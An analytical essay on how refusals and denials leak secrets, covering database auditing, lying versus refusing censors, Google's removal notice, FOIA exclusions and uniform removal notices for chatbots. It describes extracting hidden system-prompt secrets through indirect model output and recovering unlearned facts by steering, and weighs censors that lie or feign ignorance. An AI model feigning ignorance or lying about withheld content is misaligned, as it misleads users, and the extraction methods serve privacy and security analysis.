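The auditor followed its instructions, but its denial still revealed every number in the database. Deng (2010) explains in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* that the auditor bases its decision on secret values the user doesn't have, so the decision carries information about those values.

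Deng's other example is closer to Ruth Pellow's situation, because the denial singles out one member of a group. The user knows that the largest of four numbers is 10 and asks for the largest of the first three. The auditor denies the query. The answer would have been harmless if any of those three were 10, so the user can infer from the denial that the fourth number, which the query didn't cover, is 10.

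A denial that leaves several possibilities open can still reveal a secret once a later answer rules some of them out. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the user must not learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two, which tells the user that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

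Earlier designers of database auditors had overlooked the problem. In a Stanford doctoral thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) reports that an attacker could use some of these auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

### Denials that the user could have predicted

The remedy for denials that leak information is simulatable auditing, which Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim introduced in 2005 and published in a journal as *Denials leak information* (2013). An auditor is simulatable if someone without access to the data could reproduce all its decisions to answer or deny, using only the new query, the earlier queries and the earlier answers. The user has all of these, so they could have predicted the denial and learn nothing from seeing it.

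In the example with three numbers, a simulatable auditor decides whether to reveal the largest without looking at the actual numbers. It checks whether any three numbers that add up to 15 would make the answer dangerous. The numbers 5, 5 and 5 would, so it denies the query whatever the numbers are. The drawback is that if they are 1, 4 and 10, the user is denied a harmless answer.

The same fix works for limits on probabilities. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* begin with a rule that rejects a query if the answer would lead the attacker to assign more than 15% probability to the actual secret. A rejection under this rule can reveal information, so the slides replace it with a rule that checks the limit for every possible secret.

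*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that calculates everything each denial reveals and accounts for it when judging later queries. This should help when an attacker needs many queries to assemble a secret. It would probably do little for Pellow, because a single removal notice can make people suspicious.

### Why a safe censor refuses harmless questions

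Controlled query evaluation applies similar reasoning to facts instead of numbers. Suppose an employer can query a database about job applicants, some of whom have cancer. The administrator writes a list of potential secrets, which are statements that, if true, the employer must not learn. "This applicant has cancer" could be on the list for every applicant, healthy or not. The system keeps a user log, a record of what the employer presumably knew at the start and has learned from the answers so far. Before each reply, a program called the censor checks whether the log and the new answer together would imply a potential secret.

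A simple censor would refuse only when the true answer revealed a secret. If an employer asked whether a job applicant had cancer, it would answer "no" for an applicant without cancer and refuse for one with it, so an employer who knew the rule would read every refusal as "yes". The *Glomarization FAQ*, an essay on refusing to confirm or deny things, describes someone who truthfully denies a series of crimes to the police and declines to comment on just one. To keep the secret without lying, that person must also decline to comment on crimes they never committed.

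In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert worked out which extra refusals a censor needs when the database has gaps, so that the true answer may be "don't know". They assumed the user knows the list of potential secrets and how the censor works.

| Which answer would reveal a secret | True answer is yes | True answer is no | Database has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either yes or no | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse (extra) |
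| Only yes | Refuse | "No" | Refuse (extra) |
| Only no | "Yes" | Refuse | Refuse (extra) |
| Neither | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" |

The four unmarked refusals hide answers that would reveal a secret directly. The three extra ones stop the user from working out the secret from a refusal, and Biskup and Weibert proved that no safe censor of this kind can use fewer. All three apply when the database has no answer. In the cancer example, the censor refuses both for applicants who have cancer and for those whose health the database doesn't record, so a refusal doesn't reveal which group an applicant is in. The censor can still answer truthfully about healthy applicants.

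If the database has no gaps, the censor can't use them to hide the secret and must refuse for healthy applicants too. A provider's record of its own removals has no gaps, because the provider either removed content about Pellow or didn't. If it wants to keep that removal secret, it can't answer "no, we removed nothing" when users ask about other people.

### Why "don't know" can be unsafe to admit

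The top row of the table is the least obvious. If both "yes" and "no" would reveal a secret, the censor has to refuse both. Always saying "don't know" when that is true also gives information away, because a refusal then shows that the database has an answer.

*Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* gives the example of Jim, who secretly goes to a football match when he is supposed to be doing housework. His wife must not find out that he knows whether his team won, because that would show he was at the match. If he would normally tell her when he didn't know the result, refusing to answer would reveal that he does.

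Learning that an answer exists can also reveal the answer. Biskup and Weibert show this with logical symbols. In an invented hospital example with the same pattern, a user knows that a patient takes either drug A, which treats only cancer, or drug B, which treats only HIV. Both illnesses are potential secrets. The censor refuses to give an answer that would reveal either one, but tells the user whenever the database has no answer.

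1. The user asks whether the patient has a monthly blood test. The reply is "don't know".
2. The user asks whether everyone on drug B has that test. The reply is "yes".
3. The user asks whether the patient takes drug A. The censor refuses.

The user can infer from the refusal that the database has an answer. If the answer were "no", the patient would be on drug B, and the database would imply that the patient has the test. But the reply about the test was "don't know", so the answer must be "yes", and the patient has cancer. With the extra refusal in the top row, the censor would also have refused if the database had no answer, and the argument would fail.

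This creates a problem for chatbots, because a model that truthfully says "I don't know" about most people and refuses only about Pellow reveals that it has information about her. To prevent this, the provider would have to make the model refuse in some cases where "I don't know" is true. If unlearning has really removed the story, the problem goes away, because the model can truthfully say "I don't know" about Pellow too.

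### Lying, refusing and combining the two

A censor can also lie. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) covers refusing, lying and a combination of the two in a single framework.

With refusal, users can rely on every answer they get, which matters to a nurse choosing a patient's medication. But users can see that the system is withholding something, and they lose harmless answers because of the extra refusals.

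Lying is less conspicuous, but the censor can run out of safe lies. In the hospital example, "yes" would reveal cancer and "no" would reveal HIV. "Don't know" might still be safe, but if it would also reveal a secret, the censor has no safe answer, which *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) calls a "hopeless situation". A database without gaps can't plausibly answer "don't know", so its censor runs out of safe answers sooner. A censor that only lies must therefore stop users from learning even that at least one of several secrets is true.

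Under the combined method, the censor lies if a safe lie is available and refuses only if every possible reply would reveal a secret. This can give more useful answers than lying or refusing alone. The refusals reveal nothing about the true answer, because the censor would have refused whatever the true answer was.

The methods look very different, but they are surprisingly similar in the case most like Pellow's, where only "yes" would reveal a secret.

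| Method | True answer is yes | True answer is no | Database has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | Refuse | "No" | Refuse |
| Lying only, or combined | "Don't know" | "No" | "Don't know" |

Lying and refusing both hide the secret by giving the same reply whether the true answer is yes or the database has no answer, so the lie adds no secrecy here. Anyone who defends feigned ignorance as necessary for privacy has to explain why refusing in the same cases wouldn't protect the person equally well. With refusal, though, users lose a truthful "don't know" when the database has no answer.

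These comparisons assume that the user knows the list of potential secrets. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, studied users who don't know it and found that refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. These users can't tell which row of the censor's table applies, so a refusal is harder for them to interpret and the censor can be less strict.

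A chatbot provider could refuse less often if its policy stayed secret, but relying on that secrecy for long would be unwise. Outsiders have already pieced together a list of names blocked by ChatGPT and most of the topics another model refuses. It is safer to assume that users will learn the policy, and to keep secret only which of the people it covers have had something removed.

### The condition for a removal notice

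For a language model, the simulatable rule becomes a condition on the list of removals. Whether a notice appears may depend on the question, the conversation so far and the provider's published rules, but not on the list. In symbols, for any two possible lists L₁ and L₂:

probability of a notice, given the question, the conversation and L₁ = probability of a notice, given the question, the conversation and L₂

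An outsider who has the published rules but not the list could then predict notices as well as the provider. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so a notice about Pellow does not change the user's estimate.

This is stricter than the usual definition of safety in controlled query evaluation, which requires only that some other database, in which the secret isn't true, would have produced the same replies. The user can't be certain of the secret, but may still be fairly sure. A model that gave false notices for 1 name in 100,000 could meet this definition, because any notice might be false. In the earlier example, users would still be 91% sure that Pellow had something removed.

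Using the same words for every notice isn't enough to meet the condition. ChatGPT's error message was identical for all six blocked names, but it appeared only for names on the list. A rule would meet the condition if it gave a notice in reply to every question about why a private person left a job, whether or not Pellow was on the list. The rule would no longer meet the condition if an engineer switched off the notice for everybody who had nothing removed.

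The rest of the reply can also reveal a removal. If the model gives the same notice for everyone but then explains every resignation except Pellow's, the missing explanation exposes her. The provider could protect her by withholding such explanations for all private people, but this would also block many harmless answers. Alternatively, it could rely on explanations also being missing for people the model never learned about. The reply as a whole would then still be some evidence of a removal, even though the notice alone would not be.

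### How a language model differs from a database

In this theory, a censor can determine whether a statement follows from the database, but nobody can do the same for a language model. Xiang and colleagues used steering to recover facts that had seemed almost completely gone, so a provider may not know which column of the censor's table applies to Pellow. A predictable rule is therefore more attractive, because the provider can apply it without knowing what remains in the model.

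Free-form questions make secrets harder to protect, because database theorists prove their guarantees for a fixed type of query, and a small extension can break them. In *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024) found that one method was safe for questions that join facts with "and", but not once users could join them with "or". One of their example policies forbids a user from learning both a person's name and date of birth. The method finds every largest set of answers that respects the policy, and confirms only what all these sets support. In this example, one set includes the name and another includes the date of birth.

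Suppose the person is called Ann and was born on 3 May. The system won't confirm either fact separately, because each is missing from one of the sets. But it will confirm the statement "her name is Ann or she was born on 3 May", since every set supports that. A user who knows the method can infer that the database holds both a name and a date of birth for her, because the system would have confirmed either fact if the database had held only that one. A more cautious version of the method, which answers fewer questions, restores the guarantee.

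A chatbot user can ask about Pellow in a poem, in Portuguese or through a story about a woman like her. A separate program would probably have to decide whether each question falls under the rule, and it would make mistakes. Random mistakes wouldn't expose her. But if the developers had tested the program mostly on people who had complained, it might detect questions about them more reliably, and the notices would again depend on the list.

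The censors described above always give the same reply in the same situation, whereas a model's output usually varies. Small differences add up when a user repeats a question. Suppose a notice appears 99% of the time for people with a removal and 95% of the time for others. One notice has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. If the user asks 100 times and gets a notice every time, the ratio is about 62, assuming the replies are independent.

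A model can also leak a secret through its other writing, even if it refuses every direct request for it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models with a secret number in their instructions. They refused all 160 direct requests for the number, with some saying they had no secret code and others acknowledging confidential instructions, but their other output still revealed information about it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested secret words. A model told not to reveal "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Telling models to hide the word pushed their writing in the opposite direction, which was also detectable. In the story written to hide "patience", a man threw a plate and sped off in a car.

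These models had the secret in their prompts, so the results apply most directly to a chatbot with hidden instructions not to discuss Pellow. The chatbot's provider would do better to keep the removal list away from the model that writes the replies. This wouldn't erase the traces that unlearning can leave in the weights, because the forget set has already affected them.

Outside knowledge is also a problem for databases. Bonatti warns in *A False Sense of Security* that research on protecting knowledge bases often describes the attacker in too little detail, which makes some methods seem safer than they are. Shmatikov gives a small example with four secret numbers, w, x, y and z. The auditor reveals that x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. These equations have many solutions if the numbers can take any value. But a user who knows that every number is either 0 or 1 can work out that x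 and y are 0, while w and z are 1.

A user log can account for such knowledge only if someone includes it. A chatbot provider can't list everything its users have read, and users can also pool their replies, as they did on Reddit. A notice that meets the condition reveals nothing about the removal list, whatever else users know. But an ordinary answer can still reveal a secret when combined with what a user already knows. If the model says that the school board discovered missing money on a Monday, a user who remembers that Pellow resigned the next day may guess why.

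## Uniform notices in web search and freedom-of-information replies

For years, Google and American law enforcement agencies have given people the same notice whether or not anything was missing. Google shows its notice on searches for people's names in Europe, and the agencies include theirs in replies to requests for government records. Both notices come close to meeting the condition for a safe refusal. Most of the leaks came from other sources, such as Google's messages to publishers and the FBI's internal paperwork.

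### Google's notice on name searches

Google introduced its notice after the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the *Google Spain* case in May 2014. Mario Costeja González had complained that searches for his name led to two newspaper articles from 1998 about a debt he had since settled. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their names. The articles stay online, and people can still find them with other search terms.

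Google planned to mark results affected by right-to-be-forgotten removals, as it did when it removed links to pirated content. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice* (2014) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that regulators objected because the marks would show that some individuals had wanted information suppressed. When Google began removing links that June, it instead put one sentence at the bottom of the results for most name searches: "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe."

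Software adds the sentence to any search that appears to be for a name. Within days, a Google+ user called Willem van Lynden reported seeing it for several friends who had never asked Google to remove anything. Under the original plan, a notice on an unusual name would almost have identified the person who asked. Showing the notice for people like van Lynden's friends made it harder to tell who had made a request.

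Europe's data protection regulators published their test that November in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014), also called WP225. A notice is acceptable only if it never lets users work out that a specific person asked for links to be removed. The regulators also objected to any notice shown only where links had been removed, although the test, read literally, might allow one if the name is so common that nobody could tell which Emily White had asked. They pointed out that no data protection rule requires a notice, and that inconsistent use could mislead people. Because it is hard to decide which searches are for names, they advised putting a general statement permanently on the search engine's pages.

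A permanent statement would fully meet the condition for a safe refusal, because it would appear whatever the user typed. Whether Google's notice appears depends on the search, so it is safe only if Google does not use the list of removals to decide which searches count as names.

The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in 2018 and issued its own guidelines on search engines in 2020. These mostly concern when a link should be removed, and don't appear to set a new test for notices to users. In August 2026 Google still said on its FAQ page that it showed the notice for "most names, not just pages that have been affected by a removal". Google also calls the 2014 judgment "recent" on that page, so it may not have revised this answer for years, which makes the answer weaker evidence of what users see today.

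### Celebrities and missing names

Google showed the notice for any name except those of celebrities, according to the Benton Institute's *Google removes search results under ‘right to be forgotten’ rules* (2014). In Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A*, Danny Sullivan reports that a source told him Google was also still building its database of names and would probably never complete it. Sullivan guessed that Google left out celebrities because a notice would make people suspect them in particular.

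The exception creates a new problem if Google applies it unevenly. Max Mosley, the former head of world motor racing, had won court cases in France and Germany over links to private pictures of him. A search for his name on Google's British site produced two notices, one about a court order and the other the standard sentence about data protection. His lawyers were still considering whether to use the new right. Anyone who knew that celebrities were exempt from the standard notice could have taken it as a sign that Mosley had already used the right, but Google might not have considered him famous enough to be exempt.

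Gaps in the database are harmless if they are unrelated to removals. But suppose the software recognises only 20% of very rare names, and staff add a name whenever they grant a removal. The notice would then be five times as likely to appear for a rare name with a removal as for one without, so seeing it would raise the probability of a removal from 0.01% to about 0.05%. The leak is small, and there is no sign that Google builds its database this way, but an outsider can't rule it out.

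### What searchers learn from the notice

Sullivan mainly criticized Google for giving up its original aim of showing people when somebody had censored a particular set of results. He expected users to ignore the new notice and wondered whether Google should bother with it.

He was right that the notice is useless for judging one person's results, but that is also how it protects people. If Ruth Pellow applied to a charity in London, a trustee who searched for her would see the notice, as they would for almost every other applicant. The trustee could learn from it that name searches in Europe may be incomplete, but would learn nothing more from seeing it again.

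The notice can also mislead someone who searches for only one person, because its wording doesn't indicate that it appears for most names and the explanation is behind a "Learn more" link. A trustee who never clicked the link might suspect Pellow of hiding something even if she had never made a request. The likelihood ratio may be close to 1, but a user who doesn't know the rule can still treat the notice as strong evidence.

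The results above the notice can also reveal a removal. According to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, the company hides a link on its European sites and from users in the requester's country, but users elsewhere may still find it on a non-European site. Someone could search for the same name from London and New York and compare the results. Rankings vary by location anyway, but if a newspaper story about Pellow came first in New York and was missing in London, a removal would be the obvious explanation. This is much like comparing an unlearned model with its earlier version, and the wording of the notice can't prevent it.

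Google has published removal totals since October 2014, along with anonymised examples of its decisions. These reveal more about how the company uses its power than the notice does. By mid-September 2014 it had received 135,000 requests covering 470,000 web addresses, and a figure from late July put the share of addresses removed at 53%. The public could see from this that Google was refusing many requests, without learning who had made them.

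### Messages to publishers

Google also told website owners when it removed links to their pages, giving them the page's address but not the requester's name. Robert Peston guessed wrongly who had made the request behind one of these messages, but a publisher can expose people even without guessing.

*Enforcing your ‘right to be forgotten’ may get you remembered* (Parloff, 2014) reports that Google told The New York Times it was removing links to five articles, and that the newspaper then wrote about the removals. The newspaper mentioned three only in general terms, because they were two wedding announcements and a paid death notice, but identified the other two. One was a 2002 report on a court order that shut down websites selling worthless web addresses. The newspaper again named the two people whom the Federal Trade Commission had accused of controlling the sites.

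When Parloff searched for those two names on Google's British site, the 2002 article didn't come up, but the new one did. Whoever had wanted the old story forgotten would now have to ask Google to remove the new one too. The fifth article described an acrobatic off-Broadway show, and Parloff couldn't see why anyone would want to hide it. The messages narrowed down the possible requesters for one article but left the reason for removing another unclear. The standard notice, which Parloff also saw on his searches, added no information about either.

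Google argued that its messages made removals transparent and helped correct mistakes. It told regulators that information from website owners had led it to restore some results. The messages are useful because a publisher may know that a story is accurate or still important when Google's reviewer doesn't. The Article 29 Working Party replied that publishers have no legal right to appear in search results, and that routine messages had no basis in data protection law. But it allowed Google to contact a publisher before deciding a difficult case, as long as Google protected the person who had requested the removal. The European Data Protection Board repeated the objection to routine messages in 2020.

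Spain's regulator fined Google €150,000 in 2016 over its messages to publishers. In 2022 it fined Google €10 million, partly for passing people's removal requests to Lumen, the public database that Jonathan Zittrain later cited as a model for disclosure. Sweden's regulator also fined Google in 2020. CIPIL (2020), a law research centre at Cambridge, reports that a Swedish court upheld a penalty of 50 million kronor, about €5 million, for the messages to website owners and gave Google eight weeks to change its practice. Lexology reports that an appeal court also ordered Google to pay that amount.

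The Swedish regulator's case drew on research by CIPIL's deputy director, David Erdos. He argued that the page's address is often enough to identify the requester, and that a publisher can then republish the material just when Google has accepted that the person deserves more obscurity. People who hear about this may decide not to make a request.

The Guardian article *Google stops notifying publishers of 'right to be forgotten' removals* (Hern, 2024) reported that Google had stopped sending these notices after the Swedish ruling. Google's 2026 FAQ describes a narrower change, in which Google still notifies website owners where possible but no longer shares personal data about the requester. By Erdos's reasoning, a page's address can itself be personal data, so the notices still leak personal data if they include the address. If they omit it, publishers can't tell which article is affected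 and will find it hard to request the review that the FAQ still offers.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can withhold information under nine exemptions, but it normally has to name the one it is using, and doing so sometimes reveals the secret. In a 1976 case about the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to retrieve a sunken submarine, a court accepted that an agency may instead refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response.

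The Department of Justice's *Implementing FOIA's Statutory Exclusion Provisions*, guidance issued in 2012, explains the weakness of this reply. Its example is a man who suspects that he is under investigation and asks the agency for records on himself. If he is right, the agency has these options:

| Reply | What he can work out | Effect on others who ask about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| "We are withholding records to protect an active investigation" | He is under investigation | None |
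| "We can neither confirm nor deny", given only to people under investigation | He is under investigation, if he knows the pattern | None |
| "We can neither confirm nor deny", given to everyone | Nothing | Nearly all of them lose an ordinary answer |
| "No records exist" | Nothing, though he may wrongly feel safe | They have a little less reason to trust the same answer |

A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, protects a person under secret investigation only if everyone who makes a similar request receives it too. The Justice Department thought this would withhold too much, because most people who ask for their own records are not under secret investigation and would lose information that the agency could safely give them.

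A uniform reply has much smaller drawbacks when the request is about another person. Law enforcement agencies routinely refuse to confirm or deny that they have records on a named third party, because revealing that a file exists could damage that person's privacy. In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, the federal judge Randolph Moss (2016) pointed out that such a refusal, known as a Glomar response, never denies anyone an unprotected record when used properly, because the agency either has a record that it may withhold or has nothing to hand over.

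### Replies that no records exist

Congress added three exclusions to the Act in 1986 for cases in which a Glomar response wouldn't work. An agency can treat the following as outside the Act altogether:

- Records of a criminal investigation, if the subject doesn't know about it and revealing the records' existence could interfere with it
- Records kept under an informant's name, if someone else asks for them by that name and the government hasn't officially confirmed the informant's role
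- FBI records on foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or international terrorism, if their existence is classified

The exclusion for informants prevents people from using a records request to identify one. Without it, a gang that suspects a member of informing could force that person to sign a privacy waiver and then request the person's file. The agency could no longer refuse on privacy grounds, and citing the exemption for confidential sources would identify the informant.

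In the *Attorney General's Memorandum on the 1986 Amendments* (1987), Edwin Meese told agencies that they could answer requests for excluded records with "there exist no records responsive to your FOIA request". He warned them against variations such as saying that records "could not be located", because a change from the usual wording might reveal the exclusion. If anyone asked whether an agency had used an exclusion, the agency should refuse to confirm or deny it.

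Meese saw another advantage in this. Before the exclusions, a criminal who received a truthful "no records" reply could infer that investigators hadn't noticed him. Afterward, he could be less sure, because agencies could give the same reply to hide an investigation.

In 2011 the Justice Department proposed a regulation that would have directed agencies to respond as if excluded records did not exist. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups objected that this would authorise the government to lie to the public, and the department withdrew the proposal that November. Earlier that year, in *Islamic Shura Council of Southern California v. FBI*, a federal judge found that the FBI had misled the court about how many records it held. The department's current guide to the Act cites the case for the rule that agencies may keep an exclusion secret from the requester but not from the court.

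Meese could defend the reply as literally true, because a record that the Act doesn't apply to can't be "responsive" to a request made under the Act. This is a poor defence against a charge of deception, because most readers would conclude that the agency has no file on them. A model that answers "I don't know" about content that a filter is blocking creates the same problem. Most courts that have considered the practice have approved it, although Moss noted that the influential federal appeals court in Washington had never settled the question.

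### The standard notice of 2012

Since September 2012, the Justice Department has required every office that keeps criminal law enforcement records to include the same paragraph in all its replies to requesters. The paragraph states that Congress has excluded three categories of records from the Act and that the reply covers only records subject to the Act. It also states that the notice is standard and should not be taken as "an indication that excluded records do, or do ...".

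The rule covers, among others, the FBI, the Bureau of Prisons, the border and immigration agencies, and inspectors general at other agencies. The current Department of Justice guide still requires it.

The FBI's paragraph is better than Google's sentence in one important way, because it tells readers that everyone gets it. Someone with a single letter can interpret the notice correctly without comparing it with anyone else's. The notice also makes the FBI's "no records" reply more honest, because the agency now claims only that it has no records subject to the Act. Someone the FBI keeps a secret file on may still conclude that there isn't one, especially if they skim the letter, but the notice gives them a reason to doubt it.

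Other requesters receive the same records they would have received without the notice, which is its main advantage over giving everyone a Glomar response.

### What the annual totals add

The department also began requiring agencies to report each year how often they used the exclusions. The figures for the 2011 fiscal year were the first:

| Agency | Requests processed | Requests in which it used an exclusion | Share |
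|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 63,992 | 147 | 0.23% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 145,631 | Fewer than 28 | Under 0.02% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10,435 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Whole government | 631,424 | Fewer than 178 | 0.03% |

Before agencies published annual totals, outsiders had no official count to show whether the exclusions were used a few times a year or thousands of times. A sudden rise would now give Congress or a journalist a reason to ask questions. Moss reports that the Justice Department used the exclusions 145 times in a later year, which suggests that their use had stayed steady. Congress made the annual totals compulsory in 2016.

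The exclusions are more common among the people most likely to encounter them than the government-wide figure of 0.03% suggests. Most agencies never use them, and the requests they receive bring down the average. At the Justice Department, the rate was about 1 request in 435. The rate is presumably higher still among people with good reason to think the FBI is investigating them.

Small totals can leak information too. If an office answered 20 requests in a year and reported one exclusion, each requester would have a 5% chance of being the one affected. The published table avoids this by giving totals for whole departments. But a total can't show whether a particular exclusion was justified, so somebody has to examine individual cases.

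### Reviewing a secret that may not exist

A requester who suspects an exclusion can appeal. If the appeals official finds that the agency used an exclusion wrongly, the requester learns that the agency will process the records normally. If the agency used one properly or didn't use one, the requester gets the same answer in either case, that a reviewer considered the complaint and found it without merit.

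Courts follow a similar routine when someone suing an agency claims that it used an exclusion. Government lawyers always send the judge a private declaration, whether or not the agency did so. The judge then typically states that if the agency used an exclusion, it was "amply justified". A judge who finds the declaration inadequate can order the agency to show the documents to the court in secret.

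This gives people an independent review without revealing whether there was anything to review. But requesters can't read the declaration, so they can't point out mistakes in it. Several plaintiffs proposed instead that both sides argue in public about whether records of the kind in question would qualify if they existed. Three federal appeals courts rejected this proposal. One of them, the Third Circuit, thought that arguments about hypothetical records would be mostly speculation, and that a judge who could see the actual information would review it better.

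The routine works only if judges keep to it. In 2017, in a case brought by a requester named Friedman, a judge publicly stated that the Secret Service had not used the exclusion for secret investigations. This did not harm Friedman, but if judges always said when the exclusion had not been used, their silence in the remaining cases would reveal that it had.

### The FBI's search slips

Even if the FBI's replies were uniform, its own paperwork could reveal what they concealed. When FBI staff look for records, they list the files they checked on a search slip. In the case before Moss, journalists, researchers and nonprofit groups asked for the slips and notes from dozens of earlier requests. A slip might refer to a file that the FBI had told the original requester did not exist.

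The FBI explained the danger with the example of someone who asks for the slips from 50 earlier requests, only one of which involved an exclusion. If the FBI releases 49 slips and withholds the other, the requester can tell which request involved the exclusion. Blacking out part of the slip would have the same effect, and the FBI couldn't plausibly deny that the slip existed, because its staff routinely create one. It had therefore decided to withhold all such slips from the previous 25 years if the original request concerned investigative files.

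Moss agreed that the danger was serious but ruled against the policy. He compared it to building a haystack to hide the few protected slips. The FBI would withhold hundreds of harmless documents for every sensitive one, and the Act allows agencies to withhold only what an exemption or exclusion covers. The government could ask Congress for more protection if it needed it.

Moss's objection applies to uniform refusals, which protect a few people by denying information to many others, but not to the standard notice, which leaves every requester's access unchanged. A private company has no equivalent duty to release its records, so a court might not stop it from adopting a policy of uniform refusal, but its users would still lose the information.

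### CNIL's advice to AI developers

When a developer filters a model's output, the French regulator CNIL prefers a general rule that masks everyone's personal data over a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. The filter could, for example, detect names in an answer and replace them with pseudonyms. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) repeats the preference but limits it to cases where such rules are possible.

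The advice covers systems that aren't intended to produce personal data. An insurer's assistant can usually explain how a type of claim works without naming a claimant, so masking every name would have little effect on its users. It would make a system for looking up public figures far less useful. Where a developer does resort to a blacklist, CNIL wants the developer to keep the list secure and test how much the filter reveals.

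Developers also have to consider who else learns about an erasure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that erases personal data must notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For shared training datasets, CNIL suggests automated notifications and contracts that require recipients to pass the erasure on. Without them, copies of the data would survive elsewhere. But the notifications could give a developer's partners a list of the people who asked for their data to be erased, even if the developer masks every name in its chatbot's answers.

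## Wording a uniform notice for a language model

Google adds its notice to a page of links and the FBI adds its notice to a letter, but a chatbot writes new text for each answer. Its provider could therefore give everyone the same notice and still expose Ruth Pellow through the text around it. The wording matters too, because designs that hide removals equally well can differ in what users learn from them and in how many answers users lose.

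### Five designs

| Design | Sample wording | What it hides | What it honestly conveys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing statement in the documentation | "We have removed or blocked some information, sometimes at a person's request. The model won't tell you when this affects an answer." | Every individual removal | Gaps exist, and some are deliberate | Almost nothing, but few users will read it |
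| Same sentence on every answer about a named person | "We may have removed information about this person. We show this message whenever you ask about anyone." | Who has had something removed, if the rest of the answer doesn't show it | This answer may have a gap | Clutter, and suspicion from users who skip the second sentence |
| One refusal for ignorance, policy and removal | "I can't answer that. I may not know, a rule may prevent me, or my provider may have removed the information. I use this reply in all three cases." | Which cause applies | No answer will follow, and that proves nothing | The ordinary "I don't know" |
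| Rule that declines a whole category | "I don't discuss why private individuals left their jobs, whoever they are." | Which people in the category have had something removed | A rule exists, and the user should look elsewhere | Many harmless answers |
| Notice shown at random | "We may have removed information on this subject. We also show this message on subjects chosen at random." | Removals, but only partly | Very little | False alarms, and a leak that can grow |

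The statement in the documentation is the safest design because it is the same whatever anyone asks. It also makes a true "I don't know" less misleading, but a trustee checking Pellow's record will probably never have read it. Publishing the statement takes so little effort that a provider might as well do it alongside any of the other designs.

If every answer about a person carries the notice, the trustee sees it at the right moment and no answers are withheld. The sample, like the FBI's paragraph, includes a statement that everyone gets the notice. People will eventually stop noticing it. The software will also miss some names, as with Google's notice, perhaps in a question like "Was Washington corrupt?" Those mistakes must be unrelated to the list of removals.

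A single refusal message for all causes is true whichever cause applies. The drawback is that users can't tell how to respond. If they knew the cause, they might add detail when the model lacked knowledge, or complain when a rule was too broad. The message also hides the cause less well from anyone with the model's weights. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals caused by ignorance with refusals caused by safety rules. The two are worded similarly and share an internal mechanism, but the model's upper layers represent the reasons differently.

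A category rule protects Pellow well if the category is broad and, as database theory requires, its boundary doesn't depend on the list. Under such a rule, the model would refuse to explain why a local shop manager stepped down, even if he had announced the reason himself.

Two recent experiments suggest how users might react to broader refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses each. Depending on the group, these included correct answers, false answers and refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, made refusals more satisfying only when they were infrequent. Occasional refusals also didn't make people think a system's answers were more accurate. A provider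 that refused more often to protect Pellow would therefore probably annoy its users without making its answers seem more accurate.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of response on 480 people. Compared with a flat refusal, a general answer that left out the specifics reduced negative reactions by more than half. A model could follow a category rule by giving such answers, as models trained with ReLearn might. However, the paper defines these answers as seeming cooperative while being deliberately vague, so the refusal that users liked best is also the one most likely to hide from them that content is missing. A provider could add a sentence stating the rule, though this might make the answer less popular.

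Neither experiment included a notice about removed content. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a uniform removal notice on users or against attackers, so the drawbacks in the table are informed guesses.

### When the gap gives the removal away

If a model describes most well-known people at length but says nothing about one of them, the gap reveals the removal, however the notice is worded. This is the main weakness of any design that leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Even if the notice appears for a million people, the cover group contains only those about whom the model would have said equally little anyway.

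Pellow has a large cover group because models have no information about most people like her. If a model would give an empty answer for 95% of a million private people anyway, the 100 with a removal blend in with about 950,000 others, and the probability that Pellow is one of the 100 stays at about 0.01%.

A uniform notice does little to hide the removal of a celebrity, because models recognise most celebrities. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models the names of 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages had drawn the most views over the previous year. Each model recognised between 93% and 99% of them, although the prompt told it not to guess. If a provider removed one of these people, the model would fail to recognise only about 10 to 70 of the others. A user who initially put the chance that a particular person had been removed at 1 in 995 would raise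 it to between 1.4% and 9% after seeing the notice.

Even that probably understates the risk to the celebrity. Some of the unrecognised people may have become famous only after the model's training ended, and a user can easily tell them from an established film star. If only 1 established star in 10,000 would normally go unrecognised, the same calculation gives a probability of about 91%. The user could also ask a rival company's model about her and see what a full answer looks like.

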